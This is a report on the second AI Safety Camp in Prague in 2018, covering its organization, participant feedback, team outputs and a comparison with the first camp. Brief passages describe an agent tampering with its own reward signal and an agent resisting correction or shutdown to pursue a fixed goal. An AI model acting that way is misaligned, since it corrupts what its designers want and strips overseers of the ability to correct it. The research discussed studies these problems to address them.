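# AI Safety Camp 2 in Prague, October 2018: what the teams produced and what the organizers learned

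## How the camp worked and how its results were recorded

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a program where newcomers to AI safety research work in small teams on a concrete question. Volunteers founded it in the winter of 2017–18. The early camps began with several weeks of part-time work online and ended with about ten days of full-time work in person. The first camp met in Las Palmas, Gran Canaria, from 12 to 22 April 2018. The second met from 4 to 14 October 2018 at Loutí, near Prague, where 27 people worked in ten teams. Those figures come from the edition record, the organizers' running document of dates, numbers, costs and average feedback scores for each camp.

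AI safety researchers try to make sure that AI systems do what people want and cause no serious harm, even when they become very capable. In 2018 much of the concern was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking. Everitt, Lea and Hutter expected the development of AGI to be a major event, with many potential benefits and serious safety concerns. Their *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) surveyed the problems that researchers had identified by then.

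The Prague organizers invited work on a broad range of AI safety problems. Value learning means inferring what people want from how they behave. Work on side effects aims to stop a system from doing needless damage while pursuing its goal. A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off. Agent foundations is the more mathematical study of how an idealized agent should reason and decide when it is part of the world it reasons about. Teams could also work on robustness, the philosophy and psychology of human values, or strategy and policy.

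### Purpose and targets

The camp's founders saw a bottleneck in AI safety: few experts were available to train or organize aspiring researchers. David Kristoffersson posted their plan, *AI Safety Research Camp* (2018), on the forum LessWrong on 2 February 2018. Johannes Heidecke, the main organizer of the Prague camp, described the same shortage a year later in a grant application that the Long-Term Future Fund excerpted in its *April 2019* (2019) grant report. He wrote that established researchers could not supervise large numbers of students, so talented young people often found it very hard to take their first steps.

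The founders designed the camp to need little of experts' time. Participants would propose the topics and run their own teams. Advisors from established organizations would be involved mainly at the start, when they would help turn proposals into workable questions in one or two sessions of several hours, and after the camp, when they would comment on draft papers. The founders wanted to get people started on research that could lead to publications, and to give them a clear path from "interested/concerned" to "active researcher". They also saw the camp as a test of a method that other fields short of talent might copy.

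This design limited the teams to questions that were tractable in a short time, close to existing work and divisible among several people. The founders conceded that these conditions favored incremental research over new approaches. They accepted this because they were partly trying to produce researchers, who could take bigger risks later. They also warned that choosing a question was one of the main points at which a project could fail.

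They set two targets that an outsider could in principle check:

- within six months of the camp, three or more draft papers that the research community considers promising;
- within a year, three or more participants with funding or a research role in AI safety or strategy.

Neither target is a very sharp test. The paper target depends on what counts as "promising", and the founders named no judge. The career target is easier to verify, but people can meet it for reasons that have little to do with the camp. Ellen and Linsefors (2018), in *The first AI Safety Camp & onwards*, reported that the Gran Canaria camp had met it in less than a month, but noted that many of the participants were already junior researchers or had made up their minds before they came. The founders were also thinking of a camp of about 20 people in five groups, so three good drafts would have been a lower bar for Prague's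 ten teams.

### The organizers

The founders had meant Gran Canaria to be a small pilot for a larger camp in July. So many good applications arrived that they ran the full version in April instead, with three months less to plan it. Most of them were exhausted afterwards, by Ellen and Linsefors's account, and were not going to lead a second edition soon. Some of the Gran Canaria participants took over, together with the Czech Association for Effective Altruism. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.)

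The Prague organizers were Johannes Heidecke, Jan Kulveit, Anne Wissemann, Jiří Nádvorník, Kristina Němcová and Jessica Cooper, with Remmelt Ellen as an adviser. Ellen had organized the first camp, in Gran Canaria, with Nandi Schoots, Linda Linsefors, Tom McGrath, Kristoffersson and Wissemann. Only Wissemann was on both organizing teams. At the first camp she had looked after supplies and been one of two mentors to whom participants could bring personal or team problems. Cooper had participated in that camp, according to AI Safety Camp's list of outputs, a spreadsheet of papers, software and posts from camp teams.

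Organizers and participants overlapped in Prague too. The same spreadsheet lists Heidecke and Kulveit as members of research teams. Linsefors returned as a participant, and Schoots seems to have done so too, since one team included a "Nandi". Some of the camp's research therefore came from people who had helped found or run it, so not all of it shows what the camp did for newcomers.

Several of these people were also involved in the Human-aligned AI Summer School, held in Prague in August of that year. *Human-Aligned AI Summer School* (2018), written by an attendee, summarizes about 15 hours of talks there on value learning, agent foundations, the limits of human rationality and side effects. To prevent confusion between the two events, a commenter on the summary explained that the summer school had an academic format, with talks and university backing, while the October camp offered a lot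 of time for independent research, little structured program and no talks by senior researchers. Ellen and Linsefors made a similar distinction. They said the camp had no teachers and was for people who already accepted the case for AI safety research and knew enough to attempt some together, though not everyone needed research experience.

### From application to final presentation

Much of what is known about how the Prague stages went comes from AI Safety Camp's anonymous feedback document, which contains 21 participants' answers to a questionnaire.

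Attendance was free. Fifty-seven people applied; the organizers interviewed 44 and accepted 37, of whom 27 came. Most respondents remembered a friendly and informative interview, but it seems to have been a weak way to choose between candidates. One recalled no technical questions. Another found the conversation so unstructured that comparing applicants must have been hard, and a third answered written questions instead of having a call. One suggested that a work test or a standardized form would have shown people's skills better.

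Participants then proposed topics, discussed them in video calls and voted. Some calls came at short notice, and several people were unsure what the calls were for or how the vote would lead to teams. Another complaint was that many proposals described an interesting area but contained no definite question about it. One participant had avoided a couple of groups for that reason, and urged the organizers to make every team write down a research question before anyone joined it. Another wanted proposals to be deeper and more concrete before the vote.

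The founders had warned about this weakness in February. Their remedy was expert advice at this stage, but in Prague that advice was uneven. One team got detailed comments from three advisors. A member of another team had hoped for more support from senior researchers, which the interview had led them to expect. Ellen and Linsefors had met the same difficulty in Gran Canaria. The problem is partly timing. Senior researchers answer slowly, so organizers who wait for the final topics may not get replies in time. If they write earlier, they will contact many people with the wrong specialty.

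The organizers then formed teams from people's stated preferences. This worked well for most respondents but badly for those whose preferences matched nobody else's. One respondent described a team made up of such people, who had no common idea they wanted to pursue. Another advised against forming teams in which nobody had proposed the topic. A third suggested using an algorithm to assign people so that no two would be willing to swap places, which would have avoided some of the reshuffling that followed.

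The preparation phase was to last seven weeks, with groups of three to five people working online. The founders' original plan had called for five to ten hours of work a week and a weekly meeting. For the Prague camp, the teams organized themselves, mostly over Slack and Skype, and the results varied widely. One respondent was glad to be independent of the organizers and thought the team had started well. In other teams, members traveled, moved house or lost interest, and nobody was clearly responsible for restarting the work. One respondent wrote, "Hard to do math over the internet!" Far more respondents found the phase too light than too intense, and several asked for outside pressure, such as regular check-ins or small compulsory deliverables.

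Some teams also shrank. In one respondent's team, one member never arrived and another lost interest in the topic. Another respondent said their team had effectively lost half its members. There were 27 people in ten teams at Loutí, so the average team size was below the planned minimum of three. Most of those who gave an ideal team size chose four, one of them because somebody would probably drop out.

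Everyone gathered in one place for the ten-day research sprint. Teams worked for about two days before giving a first presentation. They had at least one free day, with hikes, and gave a final presentation at the end. This schedule resembles the Gran Canaria timetable that Ellen and Linsefors published, in which teams presented their ideas on the fourth day, rested on the seventh and presented their research on the tenth. The Prague organizers also arranged workshops on research productivity and on the "big picture", one-on-one conversations, an outdoor puzzle hunt and a "research night" for people who wanted to work late. Participants added their own activities, including runs and contact improvisation, a form of dance.

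Respondents had different views of the interim presentation. One called the deadlines very useful. Another was highly productive until the first presentation, then felt the job was done and got little further. A third would have preferred to present to only one or two other groups at that point. Reports of stamina also varied. Some people tired after three or four days, others slowed down in the middle and recovered, and one became more productive every day and was sorry to stop.

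One participant told prospective applicants to expect "presentable, but not publishable results" from the ten days. If that is right, whether teams met the paper target depended on what they did after they went home. The founders had planned for advisors to guide drafts to completion then. A Prague respondent wanted a firmer arrangement, with an enforceable commitment to publish some output soon after the camp.

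The last step was the feedback form, which used a scale from 1 to 5 for most scores. Heidecke wrote in his grant application that the organizers tracked the teams' output and sent questionnaires directly after a camp and again at regular intervals to follow career decisions and collaborations.

### The records

The edition record has an entry for each camp from AISC1 to AISC10, and shows how many of the figures changed from an earlier edition. Its average scores for Prague match those calculated from the feedback document, which gives the number of people who chose each score, except for one rounding difference of 0.01. Some of the record's other figures are slightly inaccurate. It lists 31 applicants and 27 acceptances for Gran Canaria, where Ellen and Linsefors counted 32 and 25, and its closing balance for Prague is 60 euros too high given the income and costs listed beside it. Errors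 of this size hardly affect the broad picture, but they are a reason not to give much weight to small differences between camps.

The feedback document is more detailed, but the organizers edited it before sharing it. They replaced names with an X. Where respondents described a participant who had a large negative effect on their experience, the editor omitted some answers and used more neutral wording to protect people's privacy. Some blunt complaints about individuals remain, but others may originally have been harsher. If all 21 forms came from people who attended, six of the 27 participants are missing from the document, and it doesn't show whether they were more or less satisfied than the rest. The answers are good evidence of how the camp felt to those who replied, but they were collected too early to show what became of the research.

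The main source for what the teams produced is the list of outputs. Each row gives the edition, team, participants, format, title and link, with space for comments, and a line at the top invites readers to add papers and posts. The list has nine entries for Prague, from eight of its ten teams. Because it relies on contributions, the other two teams may have produced something that nobody added. Comments sometimes clarify how much of the work was done as part of the camp. According to a comment on one Gran Canaria post, the share was about a quarter. The list has no column for dates, so readers have to check the work itself to see whether a draft appeared within six months.

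Heidecke's application, as Habryka posted it in *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), also links to an overview of the Prague projects on the camp's website. The link's address is dated 7 December 2018, but the overview itself has not been found. Neither LessWrong's nor the EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp* page lists a post summarizing the Prague results.

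## What the Prague teams produced

AI Safety Camp's list of outputs has nine entries from Prague: two papers, three pieces of software and four posts or documents. The team that worked on corrupt rewards produced two of the nine, a paper and its code.

| Team | People listed | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt Reward MDPs | Tomasz Kisielewski, David Lindner, Jason Mancuso, Alok Singh | Paper and software |
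| Policymaking for AI Strategy | Brandon Perry, Risto Uuk | Paper |
| IRL Benchmark | Adria Garriga-Alonso, Anton Osika, Johannes Heidecke, Max Daniel, Sayan Sarkar | Software |
| Feature Visualization for Deep Reinforcement Learning | Zera Alexander, Andrew Schreiber, Fabian Steuer | Software |
| Human Preference Types | Nandi, Sabrina, Erin | Post |
| Value Learning in Games | Stanislav Böhm, Tomáš Gavenčiak, Torben Swoboda, Mikhail Yagudin | Document |
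| Assumptions of Human Values | Jan Kulveit, Linda Linsefors, Alexey Turchin | Post |
| Corrigibility | Vegard Blindheim, Anton Osika, Roland Pihlakas | Post |

The edition record doesn't name the teams, so the two with no listed output are unknown. They may have been very small, since the eight teams in the table already include 26 different people and only 27 came to Loutí. Either the missing teams shared members with other teams, as two of the listed teams shared Anton Osika, or some of the people listed were not among the 27.

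### Learning from false rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives numbers called rewards, and gradually adjusts its policy to get as much total reward as possible. The reward function gives the reward for each state of the environment. A reward is corrupt when the number the agent observes differs from the true reward, which reflects what the designers want. This can happen because a sensor is faulty or because the agent tampers with its own reward signal.

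*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) examines when an agent can learn the right behavior from corrupted rewards alone. Tom Everitt and colleagues had shown in 2017 that no method can do this in general. If any observed reward could be wrong by any amount, the observations would fit every possible true reward function. The agent therefore needs some assumption about what errors look like. The Prague team assumed that true rewards change gradually between similar states, while corrupted ones stick out as spikes.

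To make this exact, they used a distance d(x, y) between any two states x and y. Write R(x) for the true reward in state x and C(x) for the observed one. An environment counts as spiky if it meets three conditions:

- At least one state is clean, meaning that its observed reward is the true one.
- True rewards never differ by more than the distance between the states: |R(x) − R(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for every pair.
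- Observed rewards in corrupt states break this limit worse than those in clean states. More precisely, each corrupt state has a higher violation score against the clean states alone than any clean state has against all states.

The simplest violation score for a state x is the number of states y for which |C(x) − C(y)| > d(x, y). The team also proposed adding up the amounts by which the differences exceed the distances. (The printed formula for that sum has a "min" where the description calls for a "max".)

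The detection algorithm scores every state against all the others and sorts them, worst first. It then goes down the list and scores each state again, but only against states it hasn't yet marked as corrupt. If the score is above zero, it marks the state as corrupt. It stops at the first score of zero.

In a corridor of five cells, for example, with distance measured in steps, the true rewards are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, but a fault makes the middle cell show 10. That cell now breaks the limit with all four others. It differs from its left neighbor by 7, for instance, at a distance of 1. The other cells break the limit only with the middle cell. The algorithm marks the middle cell, finds no violations among the rest, and stops. It can also estimate the missing reward. The right neighbor is worth 4 and is one step away, so the middle cell must be worth at least 3. The left neighbor is worth 3, so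 the middle cell can be worth at most 4. If the fault had shown 4 instead of 10, no pair of cells would have broken the limit and the algorithm would have found nothing. The third condition excludes such cases, so the method is only for conspicuous errors.

The team proved that in a spiky environment the algorithm finds all the corrupt states and no others. The third condition puts every corrupt state ahead of every clean one in the sorted list. It also guarantees that each corrupt state clashes with at least one clean state, so the algorithm cannot stop too early. Once the algorithm has marked all the corrupt states, only clean ones remain, and the second condition ensures that these never clash with one another.

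Once the agent had found the corrupt states, the team had it replace each corrupt reward with the lowest value that the clean states allow, which is 3 in the corridor. They proved that an agent learning from these cautious rewards will find a truly optimal policy, provided that at least one optimal policy avoids the corrupt states, an assumption they called "very strong". Cautious rewards never make a policy look better than it is, and they don't lower the value of a policy that meets only clean states. The team also derived a limit on how much reward an agent could lose if it used the highest possible values instead, but conceded that it is easy to invent environments where the limit is too loose to help. They thought the limit might be more useful for deciding which states an agent should ask a human supervisor about.

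The basic algorithm needs a complete list of states, which an agent seldom has. The team tested a version that checks one run through the environment at a time, which requires a stricter form of the third condition. They ran it on two five-by-five grids. The agent started in one corner and the goal was in the opposite one, with rewards rising from 6 near the start to 10 at the goal. In the first grid, the two remaining corners had an observed reward of 11 but a true reward of 6. An ordinary agent went straight to one of them and collected 73 in observed reward but 48 in true reward. Those totals fit an episode of eight moves, with three through cells worth 6 and five in the false corner. The agent with the detection algorithm earned a true reward of 64, the same as an agent that could see the true rewards, but took longer to learn, at 57,000 episodes against 31,410.

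The second grid had additional false rewards on the best route, which broke the assumption behind the optimality proof. The agent still learned the best policy, though it took about 94,000 episodes, compared with 45,000 on the first grid. This is some evidence that the method can work when the assumption fails, but both tests were easy because the false rewards were obvious and the team had supplied a suitable distance. In practice, choosing the distance could be the hardest part, because designers would need to know how fast the true reward can change, which means already knowing a good deal about it. The team wanted future work to concentrate on learning the distance from data.

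The team completed "a significant portion" of the work at the camp and thanked established researchers Rohin Shah, Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving for feedback on early proposals. According to the list of outputs, they presented the paper at an AI safety workshop at the 2019 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The wider problem is still open. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a specified objective is usually only a proxy for what the developer wants, and that under strong optimization the difference can cause significant failures.

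### From proposal to policy

The other paper, Perry and Uuk's *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (2019), was about AI governance, the study of how society can best manage the arrival of advanced AI. Perry and Uuk argued that researchers in this field had thought a lot about what governments should do but very little about how a proposal becomes policy. One of their examples was an existing proposal for a limited AI that would watch the world for attempts to build a superintelligent one. Even supporters of the idea have to ask whether a legislature would pass it, whether the resulting law would still work as intended, and whether the surveillance would later spread to other purposes. Perry and Uuk wanted a new subfield, "AI policymaking strategy", to study such questions.

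They began by noting that different policies meet different kinds of opposition. A basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI would move a lot of wealth between classes, so it would probably become a national controversy. The fight over AI safety standards would mostly be among regulators, experts and companies. The order of proposals matters too. Starting with something cheap, such as an advisory body, may make sense if it makes later steps easier.

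The paper then followed a policy through the stages of a standard model from political science. First, a problem has to get onto the government's agenda and somebody has to formulate a response. Perry and Uuk relied on a theory in which a "policy window" opens when a recognized problem, an acceptable solution and a favorable political mood coincide. Windows are rare and can close quickly, as Bill Clinton's did when his health care reform failed. So if only governments can deal with some AI risks, advocates may get few chances. Whether they succeed can depend on presentation. Campaigners against autonomous weapons got little media attention when they warned of "armed quadcopters", but a great deal after they renamed the weapons "slaughterbots" and released a short film. Perry and Uuk thought that AI policy advocates might have to accept such tactics, but they also asked how this would affect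 the field in the long run.

At the adoption stage, coalitions compete to get their preferred option approved. The shared values that hold a coalition together hardly ever change, but opinions about rules and procedures are easier to shift, so advocates can bargain over them. Because most legislators don't have time to study a question and instead follow colleagues or experts they trust, persuading a few well-chosen people can win many votes.

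Implementation takes money, trained staff, and people who want the policy to work. It also takes clear objectives, which are hard to write for AI because many of the feared harms have not happened yet. For evaluation, the last stage, the paper separates outputs, the things a government does, from outcomes, the effects on society, because a government could carry out an AI policy in full without making anyone safer. Officials also have reasons to resist an evaluation that might embarrass them, and politicians often want results before the next election, which is a poor fit for long-term risks.

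Perry and Uuk drew all this from existing theories and offered no new data or detailed case study. They called the paper a conversation starter, and it ends with nearly 40 questions. They acknowledged criticism that the stages model is too top-down and does not explain what causes policy to change. They also left out international governance, which is a large omission because their own example of a problem that only states can resolve was an arms race.

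*AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* appeared in the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing* on 8 May 2019, after the journal received it on 5 April. According to the review record, one reviewer found the paper well structured and objected mainly to the abstract. The authors thanked the camp's organizers and participants for comments but did not say how much of the work they had done at the camp.

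### Working out what people value

Four of the eight teams worked on human values or on ways for an AI to learn them. A common technique for learning values is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which takes behavior, usually a human expert's, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces behavior.

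The IRL Benchmark team wanted to know which IRL algorithms worked best. According to their documentation, *IRL Benchmark*, this was unclear because researchers often did not share the expert demonstrations behind their results. The team wrote a library with a common structure for algorithms, test environments, demonstrations and measures of success, so that others could repeat and compare experiments. They got as far as releasing version 0.1.0 of *irl-benchmark*. Other people later built more complete tools for similar purposes. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) provided three IRL algorithms and four related ones in *imitation*, and checked them against earlier published results.

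The Human Preference Types team started from a weakness of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). An AI that watches a dieter give in to temptation may conclude that the dieter wants as much sugar as possible. *Acknowledging Human Preference Types to Support Value Learning*, posted on 13 November 2018, separates liking (pleasure), wanting (the impulse to act) and approving (what people think they should do). The team proposed measuring liking from facial expressions, wanting through IRL and approval by asking people, then combining the results into one reward function. In their example of a dieter with a sweet tooth, the outcome depended on the formula used to combine them. Two formulas favored eating the sugar, while a third, which gave more protection to the lowest score and to approval, favored keeping it out of sight. The team collected no data and suggested a small questionnaire study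 as the next step. One commenter doubted that the three categories would stay separate in practice, since any realistic way of combining them might be very complicated.

The Value Learning in Games team produced a shared online document with the same title as the project. The title suggests that the document is about inferring players' goals from how they play, which gets harder when each player is also reacting to the others.

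*Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, Kulveit's post listed for the Assumptions of Human Values team, includes a problem of that kind, "inverse game theory", among its research directions. Kulveit questioned the assumption that a person has a single, consistent set of goals. His best guess was that a mind consists of many parts, each trying to bring about what it predicts, and that behavior comes from their interaction. If so, an observer can't easily separate what people want from what they believe. For example, a person who strongly expects to fail may act in ways that cause the failure, without wanting it. Kulveit warned that he had no formal training in neuroscience and trusted the research questions more than the model. A commenter agreed that inferring values is difficult but did not think this theory of the mind revealed new problems.

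It is unclear how much of the post came from the camp. Kulveit wrote that part of it originated with the "Hidden Assumptions" team in Prague, but the organizers' note on the list describes it as "Probably not directly stemming much from work at AISC2", because Kulveit, himself an organizer, was busy with other things during the retreat.

### Inspecting and correcting agents

The Feature Visualization team asked what a trained agent responds to when it acts. They wrote an add-on for TensorBoard, a program for inspecting machine learning models, that lets a user examine an agent one moment at a time. Schreiber and Steuer, in *Agent*, demonstrated it on the Atari racing game Enduro, with one model trained for 3,000 episodes and another trained for 10. The software blurs parts of the screen, measures how much the model's estimate of future reward changes, and colors the areas where blurring changes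 it a lot. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, had already used similar maps to study how agents play, so the team's contribution was probably the tool more than the idea. The maps show where the model is sensitive, but not why. The team reached the final round for a grant from the effective altruism community, but did not get it.

Corrigibility is difficult to build in because an agent that maximizes a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist correction or shutdown, since it will achieve less of the goal if somebody stops it. The Corrigibility team's essay, according to its title, approached this through "exponentially diminishing returns and conjunctive goals". With diminishing returns, each further gain toward a goal is worth less than the one before, so the agent has little reason to go to extremes. Conjunctive goals must be met together,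 so the agent can't make up for neglecting one by overdoing another. A later post, *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential*, developed a similar approach, in which an agent keeps several quantities near target levels that people can change. The post argued that including a target of not harming the human operators acts as a partial off switch.

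## How Prague compared with Gran Canaria

The Prague camp had twice as many teams as the first camp, in Gran Canaria, but only seven more participants. These figures come from AI Safety Camp's edition record:

| | Gran Canaria, April 2018 | Prague, October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 31 | 57 |
| Participants | 20 | 27 |
| Teams | 5 | 10 |
| Total cost | €11,572 | €14,762 |
| Cost per participant | €579 | €547 |

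Ellen and Linsefors gave slightly different admission figures from the edition record in their June 2018 retrospective on Gran Canaria. They wrote that four of the 25 people accepted couldn't come, which would leave 21 participants instead of 20. That would make Gran Canaria's dropout rate 16%, noticeably better than Prague's. According to the edition record, about a quarter of the people accepted for each camp didn't attend.

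Prague cost about €30 less per person than Gran Canaria. The real difference may be larger, because the Gran Canaria total omits some items the organizers paid for themselves. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, an AI safety nonprofit) and private donors had given the Gran Canaria camp more than it needed. Its organizers passed on about €2,100, which helped because the Prague organizers spent €928 more than they raised.

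### Team size

The average team had 4.0 members in Gran Canaria and 2.7 in Prague. When the Prague organizers asked about the ideal team size, 14 of the 20 respondents said four members, five said three and one said 3.5. Their answers averaged 3.7, which would also have been the average size of the ten teams if all 37 accepted applicants had come. So the organizers may have planned for about the right size and then lost too many people. It isn't clear how many of the ten absentees had already joined a team.

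The first camp's organizers recommended a maximum of four people per team, because one five-person team had found one of its topics too small for that many people and split into two. AI Safety Camp's announcement for Prague still allowed five, and five people are listed for the IRL Benchmark team. A minimum team size would probably have been more useful. With 27 people, seven teams would have had almost four members each, though merging teams late would have put some people on topics they hadn't chosen.

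Very small teams could still do well. One respondent's best insight from Prague was how much two people could get done in "hardly seven days". The respondent whose team had shrunk by half praised a teammate for working hard throughout.

### What the scores can show

The edition record has 14 average scores for both camps. These nine include the largest changes:

| Average score out of 5 | Gran Canaria | Prague |
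|---|---|---|
| Camp overall | 4.75 | 4.76 |
| Research sprint | 4.50 | 4.48 |
| Own team | 4.30 | 4.43 |
| Application process | 3.85 | 4.57 |
| Team formation | 3.39 | 3.95 |
| Topic generation | 4.17 | 3.19 |
| Preparation phase | 3.59 | 3.33 |
| Accommodation | 3.70 | 4.67 |
| Food | 3.30 | 4.62 |

The overall scores are nearly identical, but both are so close to the maximum that an improvement could hardly have shown up. In Prague, 16 people gave the camp a 5 and the other five gave it a 4. Response rates also differed. Gran Canaria had as many forms as participants, whereas six people seem to be missing from the Prague results. If those six had all given the camp a 3, Prague's average would have been 4.37.

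With so few respondents, a couple of unusually happy or unhappy people can move an average. The standard error roughly measures how far off an average might be for this reason. For topic generation in Prague, one person gave a 1, six gave a 2, five a 3, six a 4 and three a 5. These 21 answers have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.17. Dividing that by the square root of 21 gives a standard error of about 0.25.

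The edition record does not include the individual answers from Gran Canaria, so this comparison assumes they were as spread out as the Prague ones. Their average of 4.17 is impossible with 20 whole-number answers but possible with 18. With 18 answers, the standard error of the difference between the camps would be about 0.37. The average fell by 0.98, more than two and a half times that. Under these assumptions, chance alone would produce a gap that large in roughly one comparison in a hundred.

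The same calculation for the preparation phase gives a standard error of about 0.26, which is the size of the fall, so the fall could easily be noise. The rise of 0.56 in team formation is about 1.6 times its standard error, which is encouraging but not conclusive. The improvement in food is far too large to be due to chance.

The differences are probably a little less certain than these calculations suggest, because the calculations treat every answer as independent and teammates were partly describing the same experience. With 14 scores to compare, one might well change a lot by chance. For topic generation, however, the written comments support the numbers.

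### Food and beds

Better planning likely contributed to Prague's higher scores for food and accommodation. The Gran Canaria organizers had booked a 12-person apartment for a pilot, then switched to an entire hostel when they decided to run a full camp. They said they were "basically chasing the clock" and spent too little time comparing venues. In Prague, several respondents praised the people who ran the logistics. Their complaints were about flies, pillows and overheated bedrooms.

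### Topics, teams and preparation

In Gran Canaria, the organizers accepted people on the condition that they would find a team. They tried to settle admissions, topics and teams at once, which worked "okay" but left accepted applicants uncertain whether they had a place. Their main recommendation was to make this process smoother and easier to follow. It seems to have improved somewhat in Prague, since 15 of 21 respondents gave team formation a 4 or a 5. But one called the process "a bit obscure", and another felt they would have taken more responsibility for the team if they had been more involved in forming it.

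The opposite was true of topic generation. The most detailed comments in AI Safety Camp's feedback document were complaints about proposals with no research question. One respondent explained that a clear question lets a team discard reading that doesn't help answer it, and makes it easier to see when the plan is too ambitious. Another thought the vote had left out some of the more important topics, and a third disliked the atmosphere of the calls, where people didn't yet know one another.

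Participants in the first camp also proposed their own topics, so none of this explains why that camp did better. Prague may have had to use weaker proposals, because it needed ten good topics to Gran Canaria's five but had less than one and a half times as many accepted applicants. Experience may also have mattered, since many people at the first camp were already junior researchers, who probably found it easier to turn an interest into a question.

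Preparation was a weak point at both camps. Teams had about six weeks to prepare for Gran Canaria, one week less than planned for Prague, and were equally free to decide how to use the time. Some Gran Canaria teams divided up the reading. Others wrote proposals and got comments from senior researchers, including Victoria Krakovna, Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans. On a scale where 3 meant the right intensity, respondents gave preparation an average of 2.83 for the first camp and 2.57 for Prague. Ten of the 21 Prague respondents gave a score below 3, and two gave a score above 3.

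The Prague respondents had different ideas about how to fix this. One suggested that most teams should have a project leader and regular calls. Another wanted an organizer to sit in on a meeting, or permission to change teams after about two weeks, but doubted that more involvement by the organizers would be worthwhile for most teams, judging by how the others were doing. Dropouts made the problem worse, because a team that had barely started could lose a member and arrive at Loutí without a plan or enough people to carry one out.

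The Gran Canaria organizers hoped that advisors would be easier to find for Prague, because the Prague organizers were already at work by June. The extra months helped some teams more than others. One respondent said that advisors were especially hard to find in AI strategy, and another would have liked tips on which researchers to contact.

Ellen and Linsefors's last suggestion was to make the support sessions during the sprint optional and move them to the evening. In Gran Canaria, the fifth and sixth days included "research ducking", in which people explained a research problem aloud to a partner, and "Hamming circles", small groups that discussed each member's most important problem. A few participants found the sessions surprisingly useful, but they took up daytime hours that teams needed for research. Prague's organized activities seem to have been fairly optional, since one respondent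 went to almost none of them. Other respondents found the workshops unfocused, or thought the one-on-one conversations came too early, before people knew whom they wanted to meet.

### Research results

AI Safety Camp lists three outputs from Gran Canaria and nine from Prague. One of the Gran Canaria outputs is a personal post, written mostly outside the camp, on how to improve the future by influencing people's benevolence, intelligence and power. Another is software for preventing side effects in gridworlds, which are simple grid-shaped environments for testing AI agents. Krakovna included the software in her list of AI safety resources.

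The third, *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021), is probably the most substantial piece of research from either camp. It studies what happens when the environment reacts to the agent's policy as well as its actions. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a reliable predictor decides what to put in a box based on what it expects a person to choose.

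Such an environment can undermine ordinary trial and error. Suppose a predictor puts a penalty behind whichever of two doors an agent is more likely to open. As soon as the agent learns to prefer one door, the other becomes the better choice. An agent that opens each door half the time has no reason to change, and philosophers call a policy with this property "ratifiable". The team proved that their setting always has a ratifiable policy, but that in some cases a reinforcement learning agent normally can't settle on it, and so never settles on any policy.

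The team began this work at the camp in 2018. According to a comment on the list of outputs, they published it in December 2020, and it was later given a spotlight presentation at NeurIPS 2021, a major machine learning conference. Much of the work must therefore have happened after the camp.

Prague had more entries on the list than Gran Canaria, even allowing for its larger size. But that count treats a conference paper the same as a shared online document, and it may miss some work. For example, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano funded Gran Canaria's bounded rationality team to continue its project, but the list has no entry under that team's name. Gran Canaria was also held a few months earlier, which gave its teams more time to produce follow-up work, though by now that hardly matters.

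A commenter on the Prague announcement had argued that if money meant for effective charity was to pay for such camps, the organizers should show that the camps were more likely to produce outstanding research than existing academic work. Another commenter replied that the camps were meant to help new researchers improve and enter the field. A list of outputs can't settle that disagreement because it doesn't show what the same people would have done elsewhere with the same time and money.

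### The two targets

The first target was three promising draft papers within six months, and neither camp clearly met it. In June 2018, when Gran Canaria had one paper in preparation and one funded team, Ellen and Linsefors thought it "plausible" that the camp would reach three. Its six months ended in October, and the list of outputs still has only one paper from that camp, so it missed the target unless other drafts went unrecorded.

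Prague came closer, with at most two draft papers in six months. Perry and Uuk submitted their policy paper shortly before that period ended in mid-April 2019. The team that worked on corrupt rewards may also have had a draft by then, since it did much of the work at Loutí. The post on human preference types appeared within a month or so of the camp, but it could only loosely be called a draft paper.

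There is some evidence that other people found the Prague papers useful. According to the list of outputs, a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research center at Oxford, cited Perry and Uuk. The organizers later included both Prague papers and the Newcomb paper among five examples of important alumni publications in a funding appeal, according to Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (January 2024). However, the organizers chose those examples themselves, and the target called for the research community's judgment.

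The second target was for three participants to have funding or a research role within a year. Ellen and Linsefors reported that Gran Canaria had already met this target, but they didn't name the people. Christiano's grant may have been enough to meet it, since the average team had four members. CHAI (2018), the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, listed Linsefors under MIRI at an August workshop for the two organizations' research interns, but she had helped found the camp and wasn't a typical newcomer. Oesterheld (2019), who co-wrote the Newcomb paper with her, gave the Foundational Research Institute in Berlin as an affiliation, but that doesn't establish when he joined it. By 2021, Bell and colleagues included researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Duke and Oxford, but the one-year limit had long passed.

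It is unclear whether Prague met the second target. The organizers' list of alumni jobs includes positions at DeepMind, OpenAI and several safety organizations, but it combines all editions and has no names or dates.

### Whether the camps changed careers

Arb Research acknowledged a problem with its assessment, which was that nearly everyone who applied was already interested in AI safety and might have gone on to work in it without a camp. Its investigators looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions and found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before, not counting their camp projects. Excluding people with earlier research experience in related fields left eight who had plausibly changed direction. From this, the investigators estimated that 5–10% of participants became AI safety researchers who otherwise would not have.

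At that rate, each of the 2018 camps would have produced between one and three new researchers. A camp could meet the career target mostly with people who were heading into the field anyway. Ellen and Linsefors's early count for Gran Canaria fits this range. At least two participants had changed their career plans toward AI safety, and eight more reported greater motivation or confidence. But these were plans and feelings shortly after the camp and may not have lasted.

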